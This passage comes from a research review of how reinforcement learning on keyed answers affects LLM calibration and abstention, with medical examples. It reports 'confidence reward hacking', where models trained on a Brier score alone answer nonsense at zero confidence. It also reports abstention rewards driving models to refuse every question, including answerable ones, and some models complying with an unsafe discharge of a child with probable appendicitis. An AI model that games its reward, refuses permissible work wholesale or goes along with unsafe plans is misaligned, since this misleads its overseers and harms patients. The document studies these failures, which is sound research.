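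*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) applied this kind of correction to the confidence that models stated about medical images. Platt scaling reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. Changing the prompt alone left ECE at 0.356 or higher on open questions. A calibration measure that groups answers adaptively fell only to about 0.10, so the size of the improvement depends partly on the measure.

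Rescaling can also lower the ECE without making the confidence more informative. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling often reduced a version of ECE from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but the Brier scores were high and the predictions had not become more useful. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, so it also penalizes a model that gives nearly the same confidence to right and wrong answers. Temperature scaling avoids some of this loss because it preserves the ranking, but it can't turn a wrong answer into a right one (*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, 2026).

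Rescaling would only partly correct the model's probabilities for the imagined appendicitis patients. Suppose training has left the model with probabilities of 98 percent for appendicitis and 1 percent each for a ruptured cyst and an ectopic pregnancy, while the true proportions are 50, 30 and 20 percent. Fitting T to a sample of these patients gives about 6.6, which changes the probabilities to 50, 25 and 25 percent. The figure for appendicitis is now correct, but the other two are still equal, even though a cyst is more common than an ectopic pregnancy. If training had reduced both alternatives to zero, no temperature could raise them.

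A separate model can supply the probabilities instead. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) tested four models that read a case and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Two of them, Clef and Clef-flash, derive from language models that write their answers. Clef had a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07, against 0.13 for the model it came from, and Clef-flash had 0.12 against 0.20. When the researchers withheld the less confident half of the answers, the four models' accuracy on text tasks rose from 76–83 percent to 96–99 percent.

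The results were much weaker when a decision required clinical judgment. The best of the four assigned emergency patients the right level of urgency 56 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for triage nurses. The language models behind Clef and Clef-flash were 11 and 15 points more accurate on judgment tasks when they could reason first. On images, about a fifth of the most confident answers from GPT-6 Luna Decisions, an OpenAI model, were wrong.

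### Commitment and empty hedges

A single-key reward can be useful because it gives nothing for vague answers. *MedRoute* (2026) describes a system that sends medical questions to specialist models. Under its instructions for multiple-choice questions, the grader must mark an ambiguous or non-committal reply incorrect. If a reply mentions several options, only the final choice counts, so a model can't pass just by listing them all.

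Expressing doubt is much easier than answering correctly, so a model rewarded for it could learn to add "see a doctor" or "it depends on the state" to every reply. Empty hedging is a known risk in legal training. Hedging is also weak evidence of real uncertainty. Del and colleagues compared six ways of obtaining a confidence score from a reasoning model, and the least informative was having the model reread its reasoning and rate its confidence from the hedging language.

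Requiring a model to commit to one answer has a drawback, though, because a justified request for a pregnancy test also counts as evasive. Some signs of doubt also help predict whether an answer is correct. Testoni and Calixto counted the words, questions and uses of "Wait" in a model's reasoning. A formula fitted to these counts predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for s1.1-32B. These signals might stop working if developers rewarded them directly, because a model could write "Wait" whether or not anything was wrong.

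Chatbots can state wrong legal conclusions with dangerously high confidence. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Meta AI reached the wrong conclusion while rating its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 31.7 percent of all cases, compared with 15.0 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT. The wide range suggests that such errors are not inevitable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on single keyed answers.

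### One reward among several

Developers rarely rely on a key alone. QuarkMed's training began with supervised learning on more than 700 expert-checked examples, and its first stage of reinforcement learning combined exam questions with the diagnosis cases. *InfiMed2* first trained its model on a mixture of general instructions, medical questions and written reasoning, then used keyed rewards on 21,529 examples, of which only 2,000 were text-only licensing questions. Even AlphaMed, which had no supervised stage of its own, started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

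Other rewards can cover what an answer key leaves out. *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes training on open-ended medical questions with rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. Three language models propose criteria independently, and a fourth keeps only those that all three support. Errors earn negative credit, so a harmful statement lowers the score more than an omission. On six of nine benchmarks, the resulting model ranked first among the open models tested.

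Mixing keyed training with other training doesn't necessarily cancel the effects of the keyed part. ClinicalGPT-R1's keyed training came last, so no later stage could correct any loss of calibration. Rubrics reward expressions of uncertainty only if someone writes a criterion for them. Keeping only the criteria that three models agree on may remove those on which experts would differ, although two medical experts rated the combined rubrics as more clinically relevant than those from a single model.

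## What happens to calibration and abstention after training on keyed answers

Critics of the single-key reward predict that it makes models overconfident and less likely to decline to answer. The most direct test is to measure the same model before and after training, which several teams have done, mostly with small open models and questions from mathematics or general knowledge. Their results provide fairly strong support for the prediction that models decline less often. The prediction about overconfidence holds only in a weaker form, because the models were already overconfident before training.

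### Accuracy rises while confidence stays put

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by a team mainly at Amazon, compares RLVR with supervised training. The researchers trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge or to judge whether a prompt is safe. For each task, they trained one copy of the model on 500 labeled examples with supervised training and another using GRPO with a single-key reward. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the word stating its decision.

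The table shows results for the middle model size, 4 billion parameters. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ECE in percentage points. Training used questions from CommonsenseQA and OpenAI Moderation, but not from the other two tests.

| Test | Before training | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.4 / 10.7 | 89.8 / 4.8 | 92.8 / 6.7 |
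| OpenAI Moderation | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 |
| XSTest | 80.9 / 18.2 | 86.2 / 8.3 | 87.8 / 12.2 |

The other two sizes followed the same pattern. In all 12 comparisons, the ECE after GRPO was lower than before training but higher than after supervised training. The GRPO models were about 3 points more accurate than the supervised ones on average.

The researchers attribute most of the drop in ECE after GRPO to better accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the ECE to the accuracy gives the average confidence. The model in the table became more accurate on CommonsenseQA, but its average confidence stayed close to 100 percent, at 97.9 percent before GRPO and 98.8 percent after it.

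### An answer word that copies the reasoning

To find the cause, the researchers examined the word that states the decision. They sampled 64 responses to each training question from the models as they were before training. In 95 to almost 100 percent of these responses, the models gave the decision word a probability above 99 percent, whether the decision was right or wrong.

They then ran the swap test, replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The decision followed the borrowed reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and task, so they think the last word only copies the conclusion of the reasoning.

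On this account, RLVR can't improve the calibration of the decision word because training can only reinforce responses the model produces, and the model almost never produces one with moderate confidence. When the researchers directly adjusted the probability of the decision word during training, the ECE fell by up to nine points, which supports this explanation.

The comparison with supervised training is harder to interpret because the supervised models learned to give the label immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. A model that answers directly has no written conclusion to copy, so some of the supervised models' better calibration may come from skipping the reasoning. But *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) reports that supervised training made models overconfident on questions about time.

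### Stated confidence gives mixed results

Most users never see the probability of a word, but they can ask a model how sure it is. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this stated confidence in models that shared a base architecture but had different later training. One was a general model trained to follow instructions. A second was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it was trained to imitate that model's long written reasoning. A third started from the distilled model and was then trained with reinforcement learning on programming or mathematics. The table gives the ECE, in percentage points, for the 32-billion-parameter models.

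| Test | Instruction-following model | Distilled model | Distilled model after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 75.2 | 24.0 | 18.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.1 | 21.7 | 17.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 44.6 | 35.2 | 29.8 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 47.2 | 15.2 | 7.4 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 62.3 | 70.2 | 62.4 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 43.8 | 48.3 | 44.2 |

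Reinforcement learning lowered the distilled model's expected calibration error on all six tests, and did the same for a smaller pair of models with 14 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves calibration even in subjects the model didn't practice.

For the smaller pair, the sum of accuracy and ECE changed by a point or less on each of the four reasoning tests, so the model's average confidence barely moved and the improvement in calibration came from accuracy. Confidence did change in the larger pair. On AIME, accuracy fell from 65.7 to 51.3 percent after reinforcement learning, and ECE fell too, which implies that average confidence dropped from about 90 to about 70 percent. AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, so stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy fell, so it can't explain that gain. But the result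 comes from a single model, and its developer's choice of training data could be responsible.

Results were less favorable on a larger set of tests. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. They then asked the model how confident it was on eight mathematics tests and eight general ones, mostly of factual knowledge.

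| Average over eight tests | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy (%) | 59.3 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, ECE (points) | 34.4 | 31.5 |
| General, accuracy (%) | 45.4 | 43.9 |
| General, ECE (points) | 46.9 | 51.5 |

The calculations imply that average confidence rose by about two points in mathematics and three points on the general tests. In mathematics, accuracy rose more than confidence and the ECE fell. On the general tests, accuracy dropped slightly while confidence rose, so calibration got worse.

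Both changes are small compared with the initial overconfidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per training question from three off-the-shelf models from different developers. Fewer than 5 percent of the responses had a stated confidence below 50 percent, and the wrong answers had high confidence too.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The results of *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* and *Thinking Out Loud* conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, ECE was lower after reinforcement learning than before it in all 12 comparisons. The first paper, from Amazon, calls its RLVR models extremely overconfident, partly because supervised training on the same labels produced much better calibration. The second, by Zeng and colleagues, calls the change an improvement because it compares each model with the one it started from. The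 comparison with supervised training is more useful to a developer choosing a training method, while the before-and-after comparison is needed to check whether RLVR does damage.

Training has little room to raise the probability of a word that only restates a conclusion, because that probability is close to 100 percent from the start. Stated confidence has more room to move. The smaller models in *Thinking Out Loud* had an average stated confidence of roughly 80 to 85 percent on most of the reasoning tests, and training that never scores this number may raise or lower it.

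Calibration also depends on the subject of the test. The split in Wang and colleagues' results resembles the earlier finding by Damani and colleagues, whose model became better calibrated on the type of question it had practiced and worse on others. Practice in mathematics can teach a model to reason more carefully, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. In *Thinking Out Loud*, the models trained with reinforcement learning had a much lower ECE than the instruction-following models on all four reasoning tests. On the two factual tests, the larger reinforcement-learning model was only about as well calibrated as the instruction-following model of the same size, and the smaller one was clearly worse. Medical questions require both reasoning and recall, so neither result applies to them directly.

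These comparisons don't show where the overconfidence first came from, because Qwen3 and the distilled models had already been through a lot of training. Some of that training may have involved keyed answers or imitating models trained on them.

The evidence best fits the view that training on keyed answers raises accuracy but leaves confidence roughly where it was, which is usually too high. Overconfidence therefore shrinks on questions like those in the training set and can grow on unfamiliar ones. This is a weaker claim than critics make, but it still matters in a clinic, where patients differ from exam vignettes and accuracy may not rise as it does on the exam.

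### Fewer refusals

The evidence on abstention comes closer to what critics predicted. Shi and colleagues measured how often four models refused to answer unanswerable questions before and after RLVR on mathematics. Every training question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but the reward for that reply was always 0. On a set of unanswerable word problems, one version of Qwen2.5 refused 30 percent of the time before training and 8 percent afterward. Refusals fell for all four models, and on the team's own set of unanswerable problems, none refused more than 2 percent of the time after training.

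Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones reversed the effect. The same version of Qwen2.5 then refused 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on answerable school mathematics fell from 90 to 85 percent. It also refused 99 percent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but it may refuse many answerable ones too. The study didn't test this, because all its answerable questions were mathematical.

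*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect in a different family of models and on a much wider range of questions. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. In one of the paper's examples, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

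The developers of Tülu 3, an open family of models, released a copy after each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could measure what supervised training, training on human preferences and RLVR each contributed. The first two stages improved recall on most kinds of question, but RLVR, which used mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check, reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the clear-cut reward has too much influence on how the model treats uncertain questions. For questions that leave out a needed fact, like the one about the dog, most of the drop in recall came earlier. It fell sharply during supervised training, possibly because the training examples contained few such questions.

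*AbstentionBench* reports an average drop of 24 percent in abstention among reasoning models, but this is weak evidence against the single-key reward because the figure comes from two models that learned to reason by imitating written examples, with no RLVR stage of their own. The distilled models in *Thinking Out Loud* also rarely declined to answer, even before any reinforcement learning of their own. Across the two factual tests, the 32-billion-parameter instruction-following model declined 2,492 times, the distilled model of the same size 76 times, and the version after reinforcement learning 63 times. Most of the distilled model's extra answers on SimpleQA were wrong, since its accuracy there was only 7.3 percent, against 5.3 percent for the instruction-following model.

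Reinforcement learning may still have contributed to the distilled models' habit of always answering. These smaller models imitated the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through RLVR and declined to answer only 81 times on the same tests. They could have picked up the habit from R1 without any further reward.

Some models stop saying "I don't know" in their final answers but still express doubt in their reasoning. When Kirichenko and colleagues had a judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, they found many more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning, followed by a definite reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. The single-key reward does not discourage this pattern because it ignores the reasoning.

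More reasoning didn't consistently improve abstention, either. Kirichenko and colleagues capped one model's reasoning at various lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy rose with the longer limits, but abstention stayed level on one mathematics dataset and declined on another. Results were mixed when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

### Medical questions with the right option removed

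Developers of commercial models rarely release copies from before and after each stage of training, so most evidence about these models comes from tests of the finished product. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and mixed them with 250 intact ones. They told five models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. They also tried a safety prompt that encouraged the models to abstain when uncertain. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option when the correct one was missing.

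| Model | Ordinary prompt (%) | Safety prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 | 65 |
| Grok 3 | 75 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 | 53 |

Grok 3's large improvement came with lower accuracy on the intact questions. The other four models lost only about one point of accuracy on average, so they could have abstained more often without losing much accuracy. A few sentences of instruction changed their behavior considerably, which suggests that part of the problem is a habit of answering rather than an inability to notice that no answer fits.

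These questions measure a narrow kind of abstention. The patient's case is still complete, so a good response rejects the options and doesn't need to ask for more information. Exam candidates learn to pick the best option offered, and a model trained on exams might do the same despite the instructions.

Handler and colleagues also tested open-ended health questions. When a question lacked needed context but showed no sign of danger, the models gave specific guidance without first clarifying in 73 to 96 percent of cases. When the missing context came with signs of an emergency, the rate was only 5 to 36 percent. The models seem to respond much more readily to danger than to missing information. A reward that suppressed every kind of caution would probably make the models worse on both groups of questions, although safety training may have preserved their caution on the urgent ones.

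One low-risk case shows how strict the grading was. A patient described recurrent hand tremors with no other details, and Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice before recommending follow-up care. This earned 0.08 of the available credit because the physicians' criteria favored seeing a clinician first. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 put the evaluation first, mentioned possible causes only briefly, and earned 0.75.

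In another question, a five-year-old has fever, three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen and several physical signs of appendicitis, and the task is to write notes discharging the child from the emergency department with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. On an exam, "appendicitis" would have earned full marks, and the single-key reward would not have penalized the unsafe plan.

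In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make abstention easy. Their benchmark, MedQAbstain, removes the keyed answer, adds an option reading "I abstain", and describes the choice as a safety-critical decision with consequences for patients. The models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question itself. No medical knowledge could justify an answer in that case, so the result suggests a strong habit of choosing something.

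Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, ran a test closer to what happens in a clinic. They used a language model to identify and delete the details needed to answer each exam question, then added an option to abstain. Human reviewers rated most of the deleted details as essential and judged abstention the right response to 78 percent of the altered questions they labeled. Models abstained on only 13 percent of the questions where the reviewers thought they should.

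When the models abstained, the reviewers agreed 71 percent of the time. Machcha and colleagues take this as a sign that models rarely abstain without need. But abstaining at random would have been right about 78 percent of the time, so 71 percent doesn't show that the models abstained on the right questions. The percentages would also fit a sample of 49 questions with seven abstentions, so they are rough estimates at best.

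The same study found that adding the option to abstain increased the models' uncertainty much more than deleting essential details did. The researchers measured uncertainty by how many options a model had to keep to include the right one 90 percent of the time. Adding an option can increase that number by itself, which may explain part of the difference. The small effect of deleting a vital fact is more worrying, because a doctor who lost the result of a pregnancy test would become much less sure.

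None of these medical tests can show that the single-key reward caused the behavior. The five models that Handler and colleagues tested were trained in different ways, and their habit of answering rather than abstaining could come from exam questions in the original training text, imitation, keyed rewards or human raters who preferred a definite reply. Machcha and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by switching the reasoning mode of Qwen models on and off. The models abstained slightly less with reasoning on, in both sets of questions. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning while answering, but not the effect of training, which was the same in both conditions.

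There is even less before-and-after evidence for law. Shi and colleagues say their results still need testing on legal questions and clinical decisions, and none of the other before-and-after comparisons reports a separate result for law. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model whether a non-compete is enforceable, without naming a state, before and after training it on bar exam questions.

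## Scoring stated confidence and rewarding abstention

Developers who worry about overconfidence can still have the model give one answer and check it against an answer key. They can make the reward also depend on how confident the model says it is, or on whether it answers at all. Both changes work with existing exam questions, because the program that checks the answer can also compute the new score.

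### A price on misplaced confidence

Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer and states its confidence, *q*, as a number between 0 and 1. It earns the single-key reward minus the Brier score, the squared error of *q*:

reward for a match = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

reward for a miss = −*q*²

If the answer's true chance of matching the key is *p*, the average reward is

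*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The subtracted term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the model gets its highest average score by reporting its real chance of matching the key. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. An honest report scores *p*² on average, which rises with *p*, so the model should also name the answer most likely to match the key.

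In the imagined population, 50 percent of patients have appendicitis, 30 percent have a ruptured cyst and 20 percent have an ectopic pregnancy, which gives the following rewards.

| Diagnosis and stated confidence | Reward for a match | Reward for a miss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis, 99% | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.01 |
| Appendicitis, 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.09 |
| Appendicitis, 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
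| Ruptured cyst, 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The single-key reward would average 0.50 for all three appendicitis rows. Under RLCR, near-certainty costs the model almost everything it could have earned.

A single confidence score leaves out the alternatives and the conditions an answer depends on. A doctor who reads "appendicitis, 50 percent" doesn't learn that ectopic pregnancy is another possibility, although a later extension of RLCR scores several answers at once. Similarly, telling an employee that a non-compete is "60 percent likely" to be enforceable omits that the result depends on the state. The score also estimates only the chance of matching the answer key, which may record just the majority view on a question that divides experts.

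### Why credit for a correct answer must stay

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the best average reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model could write nonsense, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behavior confidence reward hacking. When they trained a small model with only the Brier score or only a logarithmic score, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

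A milder form of the problem appears when the reward includes credit for correct answers but gives too much weight to the confidence score. If the Brier score counts double, an honest answer earns *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, or *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so on those questions an honest attempt earns less than a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

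| Reward used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness, with the Brier score doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The proportional loss was greatest on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. RLCR is barely within the safe limit, because any weight on the Brier score above 1 opens the loophole. The danger would be greatest in cases like those of the imagined patients, where even the best diagnosis is at most 50% likely to be correct.

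### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions of the same type, removing none, one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer. The questions with missing paragraphs roughly resemble the case of the patient whose record doesn't mention pregnancy. They then tested the model on that type of question and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. ECE is in percentage points.

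| Training | Accuracy, practiced type | ECE, practiced type | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Single-key reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Single-key reward plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The RLCR model was slightly better calibrated than the second confidence model and did not require running two large models. Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the single-key model to analyze its own uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 37 to 34, while the RLCR model kept an ECE of 9 even when told to skip that analysis. In a separate run on mathematics, ECE was 10 after RLCR and 26 after single-key training, with almost identical accuracy.

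An ECE of 21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question from the unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100 percent. RLCR also did more to match confidence to accuracy than to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC on the type of question it had practiced was 0.69, so when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the wrong one got the higher confidence nearly a third of the time.

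The proof that honest confidence does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible model, which real training does not reach. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics. Compared with the single-key reward, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5, 0.6 for the newer Qwen3, and 7.4 for a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

### Training confidence after the answer is fixed

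*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) prevents deliberate wrong answers in another way. The model answers the question first, and the researchers hold that answer fixed while training only the confidence that follows it. Because the answer can't change, the model can't gain by getting it wrong, but its accuracy can't improve either. The method therefore suits a model that has finished its other training.

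The reward is the logarithm of *q* for a correct answer and the logarithm of 1 − *q* for a wrong one. Its average, *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), is highest when *p*/*q* equals (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which happens only at *q* = *p*. The logarithmic score is therefore also proper, but it penalizes extreme errors much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer stated with 100 percent confidence would receive an infinite penalty, so the researchers limit how close *q* can get to 0 or 1.

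They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on trivia questions and tested it on trivia, common-sense questions and MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (practiced) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Common sense | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The MedQA result is encouraging because the model's stated confidence became moderately useful for separating right medical answers from wrong ones, even though it wasn't trained on medical questions. Before training, its confidence had been almost useless for this, with an AUROC close to chance. But the model answered only about half of the MedQA questions correctly, and ECE didn't improve on common-sense questions. A classifier that uses the model's internal state was slightly better calibrated on trivia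 (ECE 0.019) but worse on MedQA (0.210).

### A reward for "I don't know"

The other approach gives credit for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and "I don't know" earns *r*. A model whose best answer has a chance *p* of being correct expects *p* − λ(1 − *p*) from answering. That exceeds *r* only when

*p* > (λ + *r*) / (1 + λ)

When λ and *r* are both zero, the threshold is zero and the rule becomes the single-key reward, under which guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 50 percent.

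Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried this on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. They set λ to 1, varied *r*, and trained two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion), with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Before this training, and without that option, Granite answered 46.8 percent of questions correctly and Qwen3 67.5 percent. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

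| *r* | Threshold | Granite, 2B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Both models moved in the direction the formula predicts. At a threshold of 25 percent, where a blind guess among four options breaks even, neither model abstained. At 65 percent, Qwen3 cut its wrong answers from 32.5 to 10.3 percent, but its correct answers fell from 67.5 to 48 percent. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one and a refusal scores zero, its net score rises only from 35 to about 38 points per 100 questions. Abstaining this often is clearly worthwhile only where errors deserve a larger penalty, or where a doctor can take over the 41 percent of questions it refused. The formula also uses the same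 λ for every mistake, though missing an ectopic pregnancy does far more harm than missing a cyst.

The test set had about 100 questions, so a difference of several points in these results could be due to chance. The prompt also told the models to answer "only if you are certain", which may have made them more cautious than the reward alone would have.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use the same rule with *r* = 0 and call it Reinforced Hesitation. They first tested whether a prompt alone could get models to abstain when unsure. They told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and "I don't know" would lose none. At the 100-point penalty, a rational test-taker should answer only when more than 99 percent sure. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time, and more than 10 percent of their answers were wrong. The safety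 prompt that Handler and colleagues used on medical questions worked better, so plain instructions may influence models more than announced penalties do.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others never do. With λ = 1, the model abstained on about 10 percent of the easier puzzles and 60 percent of the harder ones, and its errors fell from 15 percent to under 2 percent. With λ = 20, which sets the threshold at 95 percent, it abstained on every puzzle. They suggest λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, but the result at λ = 20 makes it doubtful that a model could learn from such a large penalty.

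An abstention can also trigger a second attempt. Asking the λ = 1 model again whenever it abstained raised its accuracy from 77.5 to 92.5 percent. A solver can check its own solution to a logic puzzle, so a second attempt may help less when the model lacks a medical fact.

### Why a model may refuse everything

Refusing every question at *r* = 0.3 was a reasonable strategy for Granite, since it earned 30 points per 100 questions. At *r* = 0, Granite had answered about a fifth of the questions and got most of those right. The same behavior would have earned about 32 points at *r* = 0.3, so learning to identify the few questions it could answer would have added little reward.

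Models can also learn to refuse everything when wrong answers are heavily penalized. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace this to a tendency to answer or refuse that is shared across questions. If a model's average accuracy is below the threshold, answering everything loses points, so training pushes the model toward refusing all questions, including those it can answer. Once refusals dominate, the model rarely tries an answer and has almost no successes to learn from. The usual penalty for moving far from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because it weakens at the same rate as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

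Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a mixture of easy and hard trivia. On 500 held-out questions that the model could still answer correctly at least 94 percent of the time, its typical probability of answering fell from 100 percent to below 1 percent within ten training steps. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the model kept answering the easy ones. The probability of answering also collapsed in a 7-billion-parameter model and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

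The MedMCQA results fit this account. Granite's initial accuracy of 46.8 percent was above the two lower thresholds and below the two higher ones, and its abstention rate jumped from 7 to 78 percent between the lower pair and the higher pair. Qwen3's initial accuracy of 67.5 percent was above all four thresholds, and it never collapsed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes setting the refusal reward separately for each question, so that refusing earns more reward on questions the model is likely to get wrong. It also adds an adjustable penalty against collapse.

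Che and colleagues recommend leaving abstention out of training. The model answers every question and states a confidence, which is trained with a proper scoring rule. A hospital or law firm then applies its own threshold. They also advise giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, whereas RLCR weights them equally. In their test, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 98 percent of the questions and got 94 percent of those answers right. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the test doesn't show that a confidence written in words would work as well.

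The two approaches are closely related. With *r* = 0, a threshold *t* corresponds to a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). Suppose a model is scored under this rule at every threshold from 0 to 1, and answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold. Tan and colleagues prove that the weighted total of its scores rewards honest confidence if every threshold has some weight. With weights of 2(1 − *t*), this total is exactly the RLCR reward.

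### How GRPO can undo a proper score

A proper score guarantees honest confidence only if the training algorithm maximizes its average. GRPO doesn't quite do that, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division can produce severe overconfidence.

Suppose 60 percent of patients with certain findings have appendicitis, and a model must state that probability. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The model writes four responses for each of these patients, of which three give 60 percent and one gives 90 percent.

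If the patient has appendicitis, the 90 percent response scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 and the others score ln 0.6 = −0.51. If the patient doesn't have it, the 90 percent response scores ln 0.1 = −2.30 and the others score ln 0.4 = −0.92. The table shows how far the 90 percent response scores above or below the group average.

| Advantage of the 90 percent response | Patient has appendicitis (60%) | Patient does not (40%) | Average |
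|---|---|---|---|
| Before division | +0.30 | −1.04 | −0.23 |
| After division by the standard deviation | +1.73 | −1.73 | +0.35 |

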